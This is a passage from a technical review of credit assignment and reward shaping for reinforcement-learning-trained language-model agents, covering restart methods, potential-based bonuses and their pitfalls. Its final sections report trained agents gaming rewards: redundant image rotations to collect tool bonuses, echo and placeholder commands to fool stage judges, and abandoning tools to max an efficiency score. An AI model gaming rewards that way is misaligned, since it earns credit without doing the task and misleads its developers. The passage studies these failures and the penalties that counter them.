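Repeating the original call is useful even though one result with it is already known, because the recorded attempt may have failed due to something that happened later. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which uses restarts to diagnose failed agents, therefore treats the repeated action as a placebo and runs five continuations with it and five with the changed action.

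Smaller effects take far more restarts to measure. With success rates near 50%, an effect of 0.1 reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 restarts per branch. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 episodes in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a software issue. The effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a feasible number of restarts.

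### The alternative and the rest of the run

A step's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose that at step 3 the agent's policy picks the right API 50% of the time, the wrong one 30% of the time and an even worse one 20% of the time. These choices lead to success in 75%, 25% and 10% of runs, respectively.

| What the wrong call is compared with | Success rate of the comparison | Effect of the wrong call |
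|---|---|---|
| the right API | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| the worse API | 0.10 | +0.15 |
| the policy's other choices | 0.56 | −0.31 |
| a fresh choice by the policy, which may repeat the call | 0.47 | −0.22 |

The last row is the advantage that policy-gradient methods try to estimate. It equals the row above it multiplied by 0.7, the probability that the policy chooses a different action. If the policy takes an action 90% of the time, the effect measured against only the other actions is ten times as large as the advantage.

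The effect also depends on the policy that finishes the task. A stronger agent might notice the wrong call and recover, succeeding 90% of the time after it and 95% after the right one, so the effect would be only −0.05. An agent too weak to do the remaining steps fails either way, so the effect is zero even though the call was wrong. Because the policy changes during training, effects measured early can be out of date later.

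The effects of several steps also don't have to add up to the final reward. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 only by running a search and then opening a page. Removing either step reduces the reward to 0, so each step has an effect of 1 and the two effects add up to 2. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides credit between such steps with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over many combinations of the other steps. This requires still more runs.

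### When a log is enough

Zhang's survey gives two results about such comparisons. The first is that restarts give an unbiased estimate of the effect, provided that both branches begin from the same complete state, including anything the agent can't see. Both actions must also be possible in that state, and the branches must use the same policy, step limit, scoring and sources of chance afterwards. The estimate applies to that alternative action under those conditions. The branches don't need identical random numbers, although sharing them may reduce the noise.

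The second result is that, without restarts or further assumptions, it may be impossible to tell from a text log even whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip. The text before the action is always the same, but the agent takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, and every attempt succeeds. In one world, action 1 always works and action 0 works only on tails, so taking action 1 instead of action 0 raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points. In another, action 0 always works and action 1 works only on heads, so taking action 1 lowers the rate by the same amount. Both worlds produce the same log because the agent never takes an action that would fail.

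An agent on a shopping site could face the same situation. Suppose half of its login sessions have expired, and the page shows a banner in those sessions. The agent sees the banner, but the log stores a shortened page without it. The agent logs in again if the session has expired and clicks "Buy" if it hasn't, and it always succeeds. Two different sites could produce this log. On the first, buying fails in an expired session and an extra login does no harm, so logging in again has an average effect of +0.5 compared with buying at once. The second renews expired sessions automatically but empties the basket if the agent logs in during a valid session, so the average effect is −0.5. Restoring a valid session and making the agent log in again would show which site it was.

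The counterexample works only because the log omits something that influenced the agent's choice. If the log contains the model's full input, the choice depends only on that input and random sampling. He and colleagues show that the sampling then works like a randomised experiment, so attempts with identical histories but different actions can be compared fairly. In practice, few attempts share an entire history, and a policy that strongly favours one action may never try another. Compressing an agent's context can also discard the information needed to reconstruct what the agent had available.

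Methods that match attempts on less than the full history can run into the hidden-coin problem. *RELACE* (2026), which groups actions by what the agent observed, acknowledges that matching observations can come from different underlying states.

### Merging attempts into a tree

Rollout-Tree Monte Carlo (RTMC) also relies on such matches and builds its tree of attempts without restarts. *RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) collects eight ordinary attempts at a coding task and merges states with the same signature. The signature records which parts of each file the agent has read, what it has edited and how its tests turned out, but not the order of reading. An action's advantage is the average return after that action minus the average return after all actions from the merged state. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that this is essentially GiGPO's same-state grouping.

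Most signatures occur in only one of the eight attempts, which leaves nothing to compare. RTMC therefore adds two imaginary visits to each state, both with the group's success rate $\bar R$. For a state visited once, with return $G$, the advantage becomes

$$G - \frac{G + 2\bar R}{3} = \frac{2}{3}\,(G - \bar R)$$

Apart from discounting and small step rewards, this is two thirds of what GRPO would give if it didn't divide by the standard deviation. So for most steps, the tree adds little information about the particular action.

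On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 49.0% after GRPO and 52.2% after RTMC. GRPO with similar small step rewards reached 50.4%, so the tree adds at most 1.8 points, or nine issues. Without the imaginary visits, RTMC solved 49.7%. The scores come from the best saved model for each method, and differences this small could be due to chance.

### Training with restarts

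Researchers first used restarts for language models on mathematics, where there is no outside environment to restore. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) replaces PPO's critic with nine continuations sampled from each boundary between reasoning steps. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the value of that point, and a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. In the paper's example, the success rate is 0.4 before the model expands a product of complex numbers and 1.0 afterwards, so that step gets an advantage of +0.6 and the steps around it get zero.

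A seven-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% on the MATH benchmark when trained with VinePPO, 42.8% with PPO and 36.4% with GRPO. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time. With a smaller model, one continuation per point was enough to beat PPO (19.9% against 18.1%), and nine raised the score to 23.0%. Noisy estimates can be useful in training because training averages over many steps.

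VinePPO discards its continuations after counting the successes. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) present Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), which instead trains the model on its continuations.

1. The model attempts a problem until it produces a wrong answer.
2. The same model reads that attempt, divided into numbered thoughts, and names the first wrong one.
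3. The program keeps the text before that thought and samples four new continuations from there.
4. It also collects four ordinary attempts from the beginning.
5. It computes GRPO advantages within each group of four. In the restarted group, only the new text receives them.

SRPO removes the blame that GRPO would have assigned to the sound thoughts before the wrong one. It doesn't calculate the effect of the wrong thought itself, because the comparison excludes the failed attempt. Every token after the restart still shares one advantage value. A control version, RRPO, restarts from a random thought.

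The theorem behind SRPO concerns an older algorithm, conservative policy iteration. In the theorem, a state is improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least $\tau$. Let $p$ be the share of visited states that are improvable, $H$ the number of steps, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step and $N_0$ a constant set by the problem.

| Restart points | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement from one update |
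|---|---|---|
| random | $N_0/(\tau^2p^2)$ | $\tau^2p^2/(8HR_{\max})$ |
| improvable states only | $N_0/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2p/(16HR_{\max})$ |

If one state in ten is improvable, restarting only from improvable states takes a hundredth as many samples as restarting from random ones, and the guaranteed improvement is five times as large. If more than half are improvable, the guaranteed improvement is smaller than with random restarts. The theorem assumes a perfect test for improvable states, bounded rewards and a finite set of candidate value functions that contains the true one. Its sample counts also exclude the samples used to test states that turn out not to be improvable.

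The experiments support SRPO less clearly than the theorem does. Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored best on seven with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. But on new olympiad problems, the Qwen model scored 25.5% after SRPO and 26.0% before any training. Its largest gains were in other subjects, such as physics, where it scored 45.5 ± 11.8% after SRPO and 26.9 ± 6.8% after GRPO. Random restarts reached 39.8 ± 13.0%, so it's unclear whether finding the error caused the gain. With OLMo, SRPO did better than GRPO in physics, while random restarts did worse.

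The coding results are more favourable. On 383 programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO or random restarts, although training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests. About half of the restarts began at or before the error, as located by Claude Opus 4.5. From those points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart kept part of the error.

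*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) applies restarts to agents that act in an environment. Its method, CRR, selects up to four steps from each attempt at a coding task, favouring edits and steps where the model was uncertain. It restores the sandbox to its state before each selected step, makes the agent do something different and lets it finish. The step's advantage is the original attempt's reward minus the restarted attempt's reward, so it is −1, 0 or +1.

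A single branch is a noisy test. In the example with success rates of 25% and 75%, it gives the wrong call a negative advantage 56% of the time, zero 38% of the time and a positive advantage 6% of the time. But CRR can avoid penalizing sound steps after the mistake. If the agent would recover in only a fifth of runs from that point, a branch there usually fails too, and the step gets an advantage of zero instead of GRPO's −0.5.

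Over three training seeds with a 14-billion-parameter model, CRR solved 41.7 ± 0.6% of SWE-bench Verified and GRPO solved 36.4 ± 0.8%. CRR used 321 GPU-hours and GRPO used 188, but GRPO reached only 36.7% when trained for as long as CRR. This is the best evidence here that restarts can be worth the extra compute for agents, at least in coding.

### What can be restored, and at what cost

Puzzles and self-contained simulators are the easiest to restore. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that can copy its full state mid-run and continue identically from each copy. Coding sandboxes are nearly as easy if their tests are deterministic, and CRR trained only on tasks that passed a consistency check over three reruns. AppWorld should also be restorable because its apps are simulated, but a program would have to save the Python variables and the simulated clock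 along with the databases.

A language model's state is hard to restore exactly, because feeding the same text back in produces slightly different numbers when the server batches requests differently and so changes the order of the arithmetic. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how this affects the credit given to single tokens in school mathematics problems. Even two identical passes from the saved internal state disagreed on whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of cases. Feeding the text back in raised this by a further 14 to 28 percentage points. The errors showed no clear bias, so averages over many tokens are fairly safe to use, but these measurements can't reliably identify individual decisive tokens. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic eliminated the disagreement.

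A restart from a random point requires about half as much generation as a full attempt, according to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Testing all 23 steps of the failed attempt with sixteen restarts each would take 368 partial runs, or about as much generation as 184 full attempts, while GRPO uses eight full attempts for the whole group. Restoring the environment takes additional time, and Zhang notes that resetting a container or browser session can take seconds to minutes. Newer methods therefore test fewer points. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge choose one important segment and runs continuations only from its two ends.

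Developers can't restore a live website they don't control to an earlier state, however much compute they have. Its stock, prices and server-side sessions change between visits, and it may show a different version of a page or refuse repeated requests. Deleting a sent email from the agent's records doesn't undo its effect on the recipient, and sixteen restarts from a point before the email was sent could send sixteen emails. A developer can build a simulated copy of the site or the recipient, but the restarts then measure the step's effect only in the simulation.

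### What scores can support without restarts

If a critic is accurate and is given everything the agent read, the change in its prediction across a step is a reasonable estimate of the advantage, though it also includes random variation in the environment's response. But a critic can predict returns well overall and still compare actions poorly. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, PPO's critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, yet for most of training it was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

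Judges and learned step scores support a weaker claim, that the scoring model rates a step as useful. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), for example, asks a fixed model for the probability that each step made progress, given the task and the log. Such a score can improve training without measuring the step's effect. In He and colleagues' experiments, judges systematically blamed different steps when they were also shown what happened later, although later events can't change what an earlier step caused. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed single documents from an agent's search results and replayed the rest of the search. How useful a document was judged to be in isolation did not predict the effect of removing it.

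Zhang proposes checking such scores against restarts wherever the environment allows them. A developer could take 25 steps that a judge scored high and 25 that it scored low, and run 16 restarts for each. Random variation among the restarts would then add a standard error of at most 0.05 to each group's average effect. The 800 partial runs would take about as much generation as 400 full attempts, roughly the number SAGE collects for one update.

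## When a bonus changes which behaviour is best

Judges often score steps wrongly, and a developer's guess about the value of a saved function may be no more accurate. Adding such estimates to the reward can slow learning. It can also give a worse behaviour more reward than the best one, in which case further training makes the agent worse. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses can never cause this second problem.

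### Bonuses that cancel out

Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually a guess at how close the state is to success. For a language-model agent, the state includes the text it has read, the databases and the skill library. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward, where $\gamma$ is the same discount that applies to later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that the policies that earn the most with this bonus are exactly those that earn the most without it, whatever potential the developer chose.

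The proof consists of adding up the bonuses along a rollout. Over three steps they come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over any number of steps, the potentials in the middle cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the last state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the rollout started. The bonus therefore changes the total reward of every attempt at a task by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

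For example, suppose an agent has to log in, find some contacts and send them a message. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the potentials of the four states be 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.

| Step | Bonus | Bonus discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1, log in | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.25 | +0.250 |
| 2, find the contacts | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.22 | +0.198 |
| 3, send the message and finish | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | −0.648 |
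| total | | −0.200 |

Finishing the task earns a reward of 1 in step 3, which is worth 0.81 after discounting. The bonus contributes −0.20 over the whole attempt, so the total is 0.61. An agent that logs in and then gives up in step 2 gets +0.25 followed by −0.50, which also comes to −0.20 after discounting. Finishing therefore beats giving up by 0.81 with or without the bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus, except one that only rescales the whole reward, can make a worse policy the best one in some environments. To rule this out, the developer has to know more about the environment.

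### The bicycle that went in circles

The standard example of a bonus without this form comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, it received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because on each lap it collected the reward for the half that led towards the goal and lost no reward on the other half.

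The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give an example in which an agent moves along a row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To encourage progress, a developer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so a round trip gives 1. With no time limit or discount, another round trip is always better than finishing. If the bonus is instead the change in potential between positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still gives 2 but a move back gives −4. A round trip then gives −2, the same as without a bonus.

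### What the guarantee requires

The potential has to be zero when a rollout ends, however it ends. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, name this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length. It is easy to overlook with language-model agents, because they can also stop by running out of steps or filling their context window. If the program resets the potential only when the agent declares the task finished, an agent in the example that runs out of steps after finding the contacts keeps 0.65 in reward that the program should have subtracted, while finishing the task is worth 0.81.

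*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress scores as the potential and argues that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policies. The proof assumes an endless episode, in which discounting shrinks the leftover potential to zero. The paper tests the claim on a problem with three states, where the agent can move forward twice for a reward of 1, or stay at the start and lose 0.1 per step. Moving forward remained best under all four potentials tested, including one with values up to 20 times the reward.

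The check is weaker than it looks because the end state keeps its potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best policy has a reported value of 0.71, but resetting the potential to zero at the end would have given −0.10. With a potential of −20 everywhere in the same set-up, staying at the start forever would be worth more than finishing (19 versus 4.7).

Their agent also works through a list of subgoals, and the potential measures progress towards the current one. When the subgoal changes, the potential drops from a high value for the old subgoal to a low value for the new one, but the reward never includes this drop. The agent therefore keeps a small bonus for every subgoal it completes. A task chain would have the same problem if the program scored progress on each task separately and started again at task 2 without deducting the drop.

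According to Müller and Kudenko, the potential can change during training, so a developer can keep improving it. But it must be a function of the state. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a potential computed from the agent's predictions. The theorem doesn't cover this potential, because the agent can raise it by changing its predictions.

The same work derives a problem specific to GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails, the bonus may be the only thing that distinguishes them, and dividing by the standard deviation then scales the differences up to the size of ordinary advantages. Four failed attempts with bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, and bonuses a hundred times as large would give the same advantages. Making the bonus small therefore doesn't prevent the problem under standard GRPO. SAGE leaves out the division,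 so a small bonus would stay small.

### The chain bonus and the reuse bonus

When there is no discount, a bonus lacks the proof's guarantee if two rollouts from the same start can collect different totals from it. SAGE's chain bonus and reuse bonus both fail this test. Across a chain of two tasks, the chain bonus adds 2 if both tasks succeed and 0 otherwise. The reuse bonus adds 2 to a fully successful chain in which task 2 used a skill from task 1, and 0 to an equally successful chain without reuse.

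A bonus that fails the test can still be harmless in a particular environment. In the earlier model with independent tasks, the chain bonus strengthened the incentive to make the better choice in task 2 and never reversed it. It changes the best behaviour only in special cases, such as the agent whose successes fall in the same chain. The reuse bonus reverses the choice far more easily, because it favours using any skill that succeeds more than half as often as working without one.

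Both bonuses are at least limited in size. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone from bonuses that the agent can earn at every step. Either kind can make the agent prefer a different route, but a repeated bonus can also make it prolong the task, because every additional step adds reward. In one of the paper's experiments, a reward function written by a language model gave 0.02 for each step forward in a small grid world with a locked door. The agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. SAGE's reuse bonus can't produce this behaviour, because calling a function ten times in task 2 earns no more reward than calling it once.

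A reuse bonus with the guarantee would base the potential on the contents of the library. Suppose the potential is 0.3 whenever the library holds a function that looks useful. With no discount, the agent gets +0.3 in the step that saves the function, nothing while it keeps the function, and −0.3 when the chain ends. Calling the function could raise the potential further, but that increase would also be subtracted by the end of the chain. The agent's total bonus is therefore zero, the same as for an agent that never saves anything, so any lasting preference for writing or using skills has to come from success in the tasks.

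SAGE would break the cancellation because it computes a separate advantage for each task. The +0.3 would count towards task 1 and the −0.3 towards task 2, so the function's tokens would keep their bonus. The guarantee would hold only if the reward for task 1 included the results of both tasks and every bonus in the chain.

Letting task 1 keep the potential could still be sensible. If the potential equalled the agent's success rate in task 2 with a given library, then $r^1 + \Phi$ would have the same average as $r^1 + r^2$, without the noise from a single attempt at task 2. But errors in the estimate would carry over to the agent's incentives, and the agent would get too much credit for an overrated function.

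### When the developer wants a preference

Sometimes the original reward leaves out something the developer cares about. SAGE's outcome reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, although longer rollouts cost more to run. A developer who wants shorter rollouts needs a bonus that changes which policy is best, and a bonus that cancels out can't do that.

Rewarding reuse is an indirect way to get shorter rollouts. In SAGE's tests, the library saved almost six steps on each task that could use it. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, this saving would give reuse an advantage of about 0.06, so the agent would still favour reuse if it lowered the success rate by up to six percentage points. With the reuse bonus, and a success rate of 60% without skills, the agent would favour reuse even if it lowered success by up to 30 points, and the bonus is the same whether the skill saves ten steps or none.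 The step penalty also rewards other ways of saving steps. However, *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that a length penalty hurt training on four-stage file-handling tasks, and describes it as useful only for very long tasks.

Li and Shi mainly study another preference that outcomes can't express. An agent that makes phone calls for a customer should not call outside business hours or skip a bank's authentication, even if doing so would resolve the customer's dispute. In addition to the outcome reward, they penalize the specific action that breaks a rule and reward the action that complies. The rules are simple enough for a program to check.

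The method was tested on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real shell and some commands, such as deleting a directory tree, are destructive. Across five training runs with a four-billion-parameter model, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent did not reduce violations by doing less. Success was 9.7 ± 6.0% with the penalty and 12.2 ± 7.6% without it. Both rates are too low to show whether the penalty would reduce a more capable agent's success.

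An agent trained with a penalty but no outcome reward can easily maximize its reward by doing nothing. When Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model with only a penalty for faulty proof steps, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs.

### Harmless bonuses and useful ones

The theorem concerns which policy is best after unlimited training. It doesn't guarantee that a bonus will help the agent reach that policy, and under GRPO a correctly built bonus may have no effect. In SAGE's task 1, every attempt starts from the same state and GRPO applies no discount, so the bonus would change all eight rewards by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average.

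A potential could reduce the noise in task 2, where the attempts start with different libraries. In the earlier example of unequal libraries, starting potentials of 0.8 and 0.2 would match the two success rates, so each success would earn its reward minus the expected reward. The potential would then function as a critic. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

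A poor potential can also slow training. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential bonus has the same effect as adding the potential to this table before training starts. Starting values that are too low can keep the agent from finding the goal for a very long time. Müller and Kudenko avoid a related problem by keeping the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1. The final step subtracts the whole potential, so a potential above 1 would make the total reward for that step negative. Finishing would still be the best policy, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid it.

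Bonuses without the guarantee can be very effective, but they can also lower success. Wang, Tang and colleagues trained small agents on grid puzzles, with ten runs for each reward, and did not require any of the rewards to take the potential form. In a puzzle where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, hand-designed bonuses raised its success rate from 2.3% with the goal's reward alone to 100%. In a puzzle with four rooms and no intermediate goals, hand-designed bonuses lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%.

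Li and Shi offer an explanation of when such bonuses help under GRPO. If a rollout's reward is its outcome $O$ plus $\beta$ times a progress score $P$, the variance within a group is

$$\text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(P) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, P)$$

When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, and the agent learns from the group only if the attempts made different amounts of progress. Li and Shi call their progress score a potential, but the agent keeps the credit it receives for progress. If it lost that credit at the end, all failed attempts would again have the same total.

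One test used algebra theorems in Lean, which checks each proof step and reports how many goals remain to be proved. The agent received a bonus whenever that number fell.

| Model size | Reward | Updates until 90% success | Training runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | finished proofs only | 7.0 ± 0.7 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 billion | with progress credit | 4.4 ± 0.5 | none of 5 |
| 30 billion | finished proofs only | 8.5 ± 0.5 | 3 of 5 |
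| 30 billion | finished proofs only, slower optimiser | 19.2 ± 1.9 | none of 5 |
| 30 billion | with progress credit | 5.4 ± 1.0 | none of 5 |

The credit made training faster and more reliable, but it didn't produce a better final agent, since almost every run that survived ended at or near 100%. The repeated runs matter because in an early pilot, a single run with the credit was 2.4 times as fast, but the difference reversed when Li and Shi repeated the same configuration. SAGE's comparison of rewards rests on single runs.

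In software repair, a natural progress score is the fraction of failing tests that the agent fixes. Of 48 bugs from SWE-bench, two thirds had only one failing test, so their progress score was the same as the outcome. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in 156 attempts, so a bonus for partial progress would have been zero every time. Li and Shi therefore recommend running the untrained model a few times first, to see whether its progress scores vary.

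In a further experiment, a bonus failed because the agent never tried the behaviour it rewarded. The agent had to read an access list and request permission before writing to a protected file. Otherwise, the write returned a success message but changed nothing. The model never read the list, even when the prompt stated the rule. Every method based on rewards alone stayed at zero, including one that rewarded reading the list. After one demonstration, the agent solved new versions of the task every time. SAGE had a milder form of this problem, since its reuse bonus worked poorly until the model had learned from Claude's examples to write and call functions.

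An agent can also do more of the rewarded behaviour without succeeding more often. On another set of software bugs, Li and Shi rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for running tests and editing code. Its productive actions rose from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, but it still fixed essentially none of the bugs.

### Fading out a bonus

A developer can use a bonus that changes which behaviour is best to get a behaviour started, then reduce the bonus to zero. While the bonus is large, the agent practises a behaviour that isn't yet worthwhile under the original reward alone. Once the bonus reaches zero, only the original reward remains, so the best policy is again the original one.

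By the earlier break-even condition, reuse earns more as long as the bonus $b$ is greater than $n/u - 1$, where $u$ and $n$ are the success rates with and without reuse. When $n$ is 0.6, training starts to discourage reuse once the bonus falls below 0.5 if the agent's functions succeed 40% of the time, or below 0.2 if they succeed 50% of the time. If practice has raised $u$ to 0.7, reuse still earns more when the bonus reaches zero. Fading the bonus to zero therefore keeps reuse only where it has come to raise the success rate, while a constant bonus can also keep reuse that lowers it.

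The correction works only while the agent still sometimes attempts tasks without reusing skills, because GRPO has to compare attempts with and without reuse in the same group. If the bonus has pushed reuse to 99% of attempts, only 8% of groups of eight contain an attempt without it. A harmful habit could then survive long after the bonus has gone. The developer would do better to start fading the bonus while both kinds of attempt are still common.

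The few experiments on fading have mixed results. On their file-handling tasks, Li and Shi found that removing the extra rewards after the agent had learned the rules protected its final success rate. When the rewards stayed, the agent gradually shifted to long attempts full of unnecessary rule-following. On the Lean theorems, fading made no clear difference, with a final success rate of 99% against 100%. This is probably because reducing the number of open goals is part of proving the theorem, so rewarding it didn't distort the agent's behaviour.

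A reuse bonus is closer to the first case, since an agent can call a function without making progress on the task. SAGE's formula keeps the bonus at 1, and its comparison of rewards did not include a version that faded. Its functions made little difference to success, so without the bonus the agent would probably have had almost no incentive to reuse them or avoid them, and its rate of reuse could have drifted. The saving in steps would then have depended on chance, unless a small penalty per step replaced the bonus as it faded.

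## How agents collect bonuses without doing the work

SAGE gives the reuse bonus when task 2 succeeds and the agent has called any function it saved in task 1, so even a function that does almost nothing qualifies. In task 1, the agent could save a one-line function that reads the email address from a user's profile. In task 2, it could call that function once and write everything else from scratch. This is an inference from the reward formula, not an observed result.

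Calling the email helper would earn a large bonus. Suppose each task succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that reuses nothing earns an average of 1.2 per chain, and calling the helper in every chain raises this to 2.16 without finishing any more tasks. Writing and reusing a substantial function that raises success in task 2 to 70% earns 2.42, so an agent can get almost four fifths of that gain by calling the helper. Training still favours the substantial function, but only if some attempts in the group write one. Once all eight attempts call any function, the bonus only increases the reward for success and no longer provides a training signal about reuse.

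SAGE's prompt requires functions to do more than return the result of one API call, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The trained agent's functions still seem to have done more, since one-line helpers could not have saved as many steps as they did.

There is direct evidence that agents game a closely related reward, which they receive for calling a tool (a program outside the model, such as a search engine or an image editor). Like the reuse bonus, this reward usually depends on whether the agent made a call, not on whether the call helped.

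### Extra calls, and penalties against them

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, rewarded their model, CodeVision, for using the right image tools. CodeVision answers questions about pictures that may be sideways, upside down or mirrored, and it edits the pictures by writing code. Each training question came with a list of required tools. A correct answer earned 1 point, and using the required tools earned up to 1 more, divided among them. The reward for a crop depended on how well it overlapped the relevant part of the picture, and a later crop earned only its improvement over the best one so far.

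In one recorded attempt, an agent trained on this reward alone turned the picture upright with its first call, then called more rotation tools, spoiled the picture and failed the task. The researchers also describe agents trying rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn to collect whichever bonus was available. They warn that an agent might keep adjusting a crop for tiny gains after it has found the answer, but show no example. The reward already included a bonus for using exactly the required tools in the right order, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the extra rotations.

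The fix was to add three penalties of 0.5 each. The first applies when the agent uses more than one tool step beyond the number required, the second when it answers correctly after a crop that barely touches the relevant region, and the third when it rotates or flips a picture that needs no tools. The table compares the complete reward with two reduced versions, using a seven-billion-parameter model. MVToolBench questions need both a crop and a change of orientation, V\* questions mainly need a crop, and ChartQAPro questions are about charts.

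| Reward in training | MVToolBench (%) | V\* (%) | ChartQAPro, upside down (%) | ChartQAPro, mirrored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 60.1 | 83.7 | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| no penalties | 55.9 | 71.2 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| no payment for tools | 50.7 | 78.5 | 24.6 | 28.9 |

On MVToolBench, rewarding tool use helped even without the penalties. On V\*, the agent scored 7.3 points lower with the same penalty-free bonus than with no bonus, and fell below the 74.6% the model scored before any training. A bonus that agents can game may be worse than none, at least on tasks that need few tools.

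Some wasted steps still go unpenalized. Guo, Hong and colleagues deliberately allow one spare tool step without penalty so that the agent can correct a mistake. Exceeding the limit by ten steps brings the same penalty as exceeding it by one. Guessing can still increase the total reward, because a third rotation that finally finds the right orientation incurs a penalty of 0.5 but earns up to 1.

A larger gap is the bonus for optional tools, which the agent earns for any correct answer in which it used an extra tool, such as a contrast adjustment. The paper takes the rise of this bonus during training as a sign that the agent was discovering useful tools. But the bonus would rise just as much if the agent added an adjustment to questions it could already answer, and blurring is one of the operations it learned to apply.

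*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on an agent that repairs software from a command line. The agent follows a plan with several stages. Besides the outcome reward of +1 or −1, each step earns a stage reward that depends on whether its stage met its goals. Simple code checks determine whether some goals were met, and a language model judges the rest. Meeting the goals adds 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one, and missing them subtracts the same amount.

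If a stage's goal is to make repeated attempts at a repair, an agent might fool the judge by running the same test several times without making real attempts. This example is hypothetical, but an agent trained without a penalty did run `echo` commands, which just print text, along with placeholder commands and repeated read-only commands. Its responses grew longer and filled its context, with little benefit to the repairs.

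The penalty uses a program to flag patterns such as consecutive repeats and commands with no effect. A flagged step gets a reward of −1 or lower, even in a successful attempt where it would otherwise have received 1.5. An unflagged step gets nothing extra, so the agent can't increase its reward by adding harmless commands.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Repeated commands |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.0 | baseline |
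| without the penalty | 49.4 | 67% more |
| with the penalty | 56.0 | almost none |

The 6.6-point gap equals 33 of the 500 issues. The researchers don't report how much results varied across training runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance. But the repeated commands changed sharply in the expected direction, which makes this the best evidence here for any guard.

The penalty covers only the behaviors on its list, so an agent that ran a slightly different pointless test each time would probably avoid it. Stage rewards and penalties also apply only in groups where every attempt fails or at least 75% succeed. In the other groups, each step gets the plain outcome reward, so an empty command isn't penalized. Even where the penalty applies, a step in a failed stage of a failed attempt already has a reward of −1.2, and the penalty doesn't lower it further.

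### When the agent stops calling tools

A penalty for extra tool calls can also remove the useful ones. *S1-VL* (2026), a paper from ScienceOne AI, describes a model for scientific images that can crop, enlarge or mark a picture while reasoning. In the original reward, a correct answer was worth 0.5, consistent reasoning 0.3 and efficient tool use 0.2. The agent received the full 0.2 for making zero or one calls, and less with each additional call.

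During training, the agent stopped using tools entirely. Making no calls gave it a perfect efficiency score. Half of the consistency score depended on whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question, and the agent avoided this test by answering without a crop.

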